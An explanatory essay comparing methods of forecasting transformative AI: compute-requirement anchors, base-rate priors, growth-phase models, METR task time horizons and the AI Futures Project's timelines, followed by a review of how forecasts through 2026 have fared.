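Larger runs may explain part of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss, so the fall is hard to convert into a gain in efficiency. Radar Digital reports that METR puts the acceleration at fourfold to tenfold, and adds that measures of capability have not sped up as much. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

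### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so comparing a model of 2026 with them means multiplying its training compute by six years of efficiency gains:

compute in 2020 terms = 10²⁶ × (yearly gain)⁶

| Yearly gain | Gain over six years | Compute in 2020 terms | Place among Cotra's medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Below the lifetime anchor (10²⁸) |
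| 3-fold | 729-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Just above the lifetime anchor |
| 6-fold | 47,000-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Just below the short-horizon anchor (10³¹) |
| 16-fold | 17-million-fold | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | Just below the genome anchor (3 × 10³³) |

The run is about six orders of magnitude short of Cotra's overall median of 10³⁵ FLOP at the threefold rate, and a little over four short at the sixfold rate. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year from this starting point, a run reaches 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms around the end of 2032 with threefold gains, and in early 2030 with sixfold gains. Slower growth in physical compute would delay both dates.

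The conversion is only a rough guide. Doubling the yearly efficiency multiplier makes the six-year result 64 times larger, and the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate is much wider than a factor of two. Nobody has trained a model with 2020 methods and 10²⁸ FLOP or more, so whether such a model would match today's is unknown. If the advantage of newer methods grows with scale, six years of gains can't be reduced to one multiplier. Today's models also get some of their ability from extra computation while they answer, which a conversion of training compute ignores.

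Because of how Cotra defined 2020 algorithms, her requirements also already count two to five years of later progress. To avoid counting it twice, we should convert with only one to four years of gains:

| Yearly gain | One year of gains | Four years of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |

With this correction, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP falls below the lifetime median in three of the four cases and well below the short-horizon median in all four. The fact that models trained with that much compute have not transformed the economy is therefore only weak evidence against even Cotra's lowest anchors.

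## Forecasts that extrapolate without estimating a requirement

Nobody can confirm a compute requirement until someone trains a transformative model, so some forecasters avoid estimating one. They use base rates, meaning how often comparable efforts have succeeded, or extend a trend in what AI can already do. The two methods now give very different results. A leading base-rate forecast puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, while extending recent trends suggests that AI could take over AI research in 2027 or 2028.

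### The chance of success after 64 years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew little except when research on it began, how much effort had gone into it, and that nobody had succeeded. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and dates the start of the field to 1956.

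Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the method treats research as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. If each year is one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years of failure. The rule's early estimates are far too high for AGI, since it would have given a 91% chance of success within ten years of 1956.

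Davidson generalises the rule by letting the forecaster choose p, the probability that the very first trial succeeds:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. If p is 1/300 and research began in 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020, and the chance for the next year was 1 ÷ 364, or about 0.3%. To find the chance by 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the sixteen years:

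363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

That leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The choice of p has a large effect on the result:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

The starting year makes little difference when p is small. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate from 4% to 5%, because a few dozen years without success are weak evidence when success was unlikely in any single year.

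To choose p, a forecaster has to decide which past efforts are comparable to AGI, and people can reasonably disagree about that. What counts as a trial is also unclear. Davidson considered researcher-years and computation as well as calendar years. The choice matters because AI research has grown so much that sixteen future years may contain far more work than sixteen past ones. If those future years contained 32 trials instead of 16, the 4% would become 8%. After considering several versions, Davidson also reached a central estimate of about 8%, and other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%.

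A forecast like this hardly responds to progress in AI. In the worked example, six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, even though models went from GPT-3 to completing 27-hour software tasks in that time. Counting computation or researchers as trials helps a little, because a boom in AI then adds trials faster. But the formula still records only whether AGI exists. It was a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing else about AI, but we now know much more.

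Growth-phase models apply similar reasoning to the world economy. Robin Hanson studied how often the economy has shifted to much faster growth, as it did with farming and industry, and how many times it doubled in size between shifts. A later model used his work to estimate how many doublings will pass before the next shift. At today's growth rate the economy will double only about three times by 2100, and the model gives TAI a 21% chance by then. The result depends on the assumed pattern of waiting times, which can hardly be established from so few examples. The forecaster also has to guess how likely AI is to cause the next shift, because the growth record contains no information about that.

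### Epoch AI's review of the models

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the main published forecasts and sorted them into inside-view and outside-view models. Its staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

| Model | Label | TAI or AGI by 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Inside | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |
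| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Growth phases | Outside | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Count of research insights | Outside | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole-brain emulation | Inside | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 3% |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

(Whole-brain emulation means simulating a scanned human brain on a computer. That model dates the emulation, not TAI itself.)

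The average depends heavily on who chose the weights. One Epoch AI staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and the priors 8%, while another gave them 42% and 50%. The median of 2089 therefore mostly reflects how much the staff trusted each method.

Epoch AI also collected forecasts from people who had used their own judgement, such as users of the prediction site Metaculus and a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety. The weighted average of these forecasts had a median of 2045, earlier than the median of any of the five models. Samotsvety had recently moved its dates earlier, largely because its members had begun to rely less on outside-view models and more on inside-view ones.

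### The length of task that AI can complete

When Epoch AI wrote its review, no widely used measure could show a steady trend in AI's abilities over many years, because models went too quickly from failing most benchmarks to mastering them. METR proposed its time horizon as such a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models at that point could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time.

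*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of that length. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

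Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon therefore now grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on the earlier seven-month trend. The dates for longer tasks depend on how many doublings separate them from the current 27 hours:

| Milestone | Doublings from 27 hours | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
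|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The calculation needs no estimate of compute, but it assumes that whatever drives the trend will keep growing. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that the horizon depends on compute, a slowdown in chip purchases would slow the trend too.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only about four months.

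*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, so models could go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth therefore looks more impressive than it was. But the scale is much less distorted above 30 minutes, so this problem does not explain why the horizon has grown so fast recently.

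A more serious doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks apply to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR warns that real work usually involves other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score, and that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

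If that ratio stayed at 33, internal work would be five doublings behind the benchmark, which is eighteen months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly as well as starting lower. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability rather than from direct measurements. It also includes very little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use. Still, the gap is a reason to expect the automation of real jobs at least a year or two later than METR's trend implies.

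### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to predict that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that figure a little because growth seemed to have sped up.

In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. In March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since METR had few long tasks and its 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, each at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

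METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her March guess. METR had introduced new, harder tasks by then, so the figure may not be comparable with either, which would make it hard to judge her forecasts. Cotra had warned that METR would struggle to write tasks long enough to measure the best models.

In the same article in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra questioned whether the measure means much beyond a few weeks of work. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but managers routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces that take weeks. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length, with some copies managing others. The horizon would then rise sharply. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing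 up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

### How the AI Futures Model gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's AI Futures Model first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

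The AI Futures Model originally started from METR's trend. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates how much effective compute would produce it. The model then projects effective compute, including AI's contribution to research. So although it starts from a trend in results, it does estimate a compute requirement. This estimate is based on how AI models have improved so far, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain.

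According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Extending the trend in a straight line shows how much each change matters. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. At 5.5 months per doubling it would reach three years of work in 2031, and at four months in late 2029. Lowering the milestone to one year brings the date forward by only another six months. (Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because he expects the trend to accelerate.)

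By August the group was looking for a better starting point, because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

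log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The least certain input is the current uplift. METR had measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff had estimated an average of 4 in an internal survey. Using 1.04 moves the date to 2030, and using 4 moves it to late 2027.

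The group's median dates for an Automated Coder moved earlier throughout the year:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The largest revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

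All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. This is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They checked the date in several ways:

| What they extended | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
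| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| How much faster staff say they work with AI | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these checks is less impressive than it seems, because they rely heavily on evidence about a single company. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The February date comes from a small, extreme set of runs from a model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues admit this failure but have not settled on an explanation.

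In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year of faster progress at one company is a short record to extrapolate from, but it is enough to make dates in the late 2020s plausible.

### What each method has to assume

All these methods extrapolate something, including Cotra's, and her largest error was in one of her trends. The methods differ in what else the forecaster has to supply:

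| Method | What the forecaster extends | What the forecaster must also choose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | Spending, price of compute and efficiency | A threshold in FLOP |
| Trend in results | Task lengths, benchmark scores or uplift | A milestone on the same scale |
| Base rate | The past frequency of success | A reference class |

Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so a tenfold error in the compute threshold moves the forecast date by about a year. A tenfold error in the milestone has about the same effect if horizons double every 3.6 months. Forecasts from results are usually more precise because the plausible milestones are closer together. Horizons of one month and three years differ by a factor of 36, whereas Cotra's possible requirements span more than twenty orders of magnitude. But this precision is misleading if the milestone is on the wrong scale.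 For example, a horizon for software tasks isn't enough by itself to forecast when AI will affect the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

An error in the reference class directly changes the forecast probability. Lowering Davidson's first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1,000 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 1.5%, and further data on AI progress cannot correct the error.

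The labels "inside view" and "outside view" hide these differences. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that forecasters should stop using "outside view" and name the method they mean. The term originally meant comparing a case with a class of similar ones, which good evidence supports. People have since applied it to extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange, and they treat all of these as well supported, although the evidence was only for the original method.

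Epoch AI's review classifies the count of research insights as an outside view, but that model estimates what fraction of the insights needed for AI has already been found, then extrapolates the rate of discovery. It therefore estimates a requirement, measured in insights instead of FLOP. The model has more in common with Cotra's than with Davidson's priors, although its median date is more than nine centuries later than Cotra's.

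### How the forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

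| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

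Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Todd scored groups of people rather than methods, but his explanation of his own mistakes is relevant to choosing a method. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued, so extending it would have worked better. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than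 it looks.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, although it described an unusually fast scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, their group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

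The other methods are harder to score. Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 includes no predictions for earlier years, and even AGI arriving next year would not prove it wrong, because events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. Cotra's model made intermediate predictions, which were right about compute and badly wrong about algorithmic efficiency, but her estimate of the requirement remains untested. Most of Todd's questions are about results, which also favours methods that extrapolate trends in results.

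Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. TAI is defined by its effect on the world, so the results that have beaten expectations are still some way from the event these forecasts are meant to date.
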